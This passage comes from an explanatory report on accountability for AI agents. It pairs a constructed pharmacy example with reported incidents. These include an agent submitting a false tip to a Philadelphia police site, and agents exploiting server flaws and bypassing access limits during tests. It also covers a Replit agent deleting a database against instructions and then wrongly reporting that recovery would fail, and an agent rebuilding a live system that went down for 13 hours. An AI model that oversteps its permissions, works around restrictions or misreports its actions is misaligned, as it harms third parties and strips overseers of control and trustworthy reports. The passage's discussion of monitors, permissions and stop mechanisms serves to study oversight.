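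The pharmacist who approves refills under F5 is in the same position as the students, because the assistant's orders are nearly always right. The queue limit under F13 gives the pharmacist enough time to review the orders. If the pharmacist became less attentive, neither the time spent nor their sense of responsibility would show it, but the test orders suggested earlier for F5 could.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

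An autonomous agent can act on systems that belong to someone else. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in and submitted the form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

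The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after Claude sent it. The site's records showed that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups the cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to escape limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It traced most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

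The case involved three safety functions: detecting the false tip, stopping the agent before it sent the form, and notifying the police. Anthropic was best placed to perform all three because it ran the model and held the transcripts. The police could not have traced an anonymous tip to an AI company. Fortune does not name a person or team at Anthropic responsible for any of these functions, so it is unclear from the case whether they had no owner or an owner failed to perform them.

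The order in which Anthropic searched its records probably explains part of the delay. Members of Congress wrote in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. That was five days after the false tip, but the review started with cybersecurity tests that should have been offline rather than with cases of this kind, according to Junghwan Park's Korean summary of Anthropic's report (2026). It then moved to tests with deliberate internet access, and only later to less serious actions on real websites.

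The search was also very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three break-ins at outside organisations but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. It reported no further cases as serious as the break-ins, but a false tip would be less serious than that. None of this establishes when Anthropic found the tip, so we cannot tell how much of the 81 days was spent detecting it and how much was spent reporting it.

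The break-ins are a clearer example of a gap between two organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Keeping the test environment offline is a safety function, and a shared table could have named the company responsible for confirming this before each test. The members of Congress argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

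Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company has since built to run while a model is working. If the model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not catch a false tip, because a model can fill in a form on a permitted website without doing any of these things. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also switched off live web access for its internal evaluations. This restriction is much broader and works whether or not a monitor recognises the harmful action.

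According to Park, Anthropic thinks it could also have avoided some failures by clearly stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary in the test tasks. But it notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so other safeguards have to remain in place.

### Why an agent can be responsible but not accountable

An agent can do the work that an R stands for, but it cannot hold an A because it cannot owe duties or bear liability. The sepsis teams' safety lead was responsible only in this sense, whatever its instructions called it. If a hospital used the program and patients died, their families could not get compensation or an apology from the lead and would have to turn to the organisations that built and used it.

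Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace some of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while Kantian philosophers use it for a being that can give itself moral law. A company that blames a failure on an agent's "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from the people who trained the agent, set its permissions and deployed it.

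An agent's account of what happened can also be wrong. In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions not to touch it. When the user asked about recovery, the agent reported that a rollback would not work, but the user then recovered the data manually.

### What an organisation needs in order to answer for an agent

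An organisation that accepts an A for an agent's work needs to know which agent acted, what it was allowed to do and what it did, and must be able to stop it. The pharmacy's team could record these needs beside each R that an agent holds:

| | What it provides | In the pharmacy (constructed example) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Shows which agent acted and for whom | Each agent has its own account, and its messages to doctors give the pharmacy's name and telephone number |
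| Permissions | Limit what the agent can do without approval | The refill agent can add orders to the queue but cannot release them |
| Logs | Show what the agent did, without relying on its explanation | The gateway records every action and the data behind it, and no agent can edit the record |
| Working stop | Lets a person end the agent's work in time | The pharmacy can cut off any agent at the gateway, and practises doing so at night |

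The pharmacy does not have to run all four itself, but it needs access to them. If the vendor held the logs and refused to share them, the pharmacy would be accountable for actions it could not examine. The same problem could arise at CoSAI's highest autonomy levels, where two companies share accountability for an agent.

Permissions have to be technical limits, because an agent can disregard a written rule. Medsker and Virmani contrast the instruction in the Replit case with removing an agent's right to change live data, a restriction the agent cannot override. They also recommend giving agents only the permissions their tasks require. This partly conflicts with the sepsis experiment, where the safety lead could change any file. The vendor could let its lead agent block a release but not edit other agents' work. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test such a lead, so the vendor would have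 to test whether it works as well.

A human approval step can stop an agent only if the approver has the information, time and power to refuse. Medsker and Virmani want the approver to see why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can reverse it. Without these, the approver can become a liability sink.

Existing approval rules may also not cover agents. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service. It deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Narrower permissions could have prevented the outage, and so could Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes, had the company extended it to agents. Medsker and Virmani call the outage a failure that no human could have prevented, but this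 is true only once the agent had started. The pharmacy should check whether each approval rule that applies to its staff also applies to the agents that take over their work.
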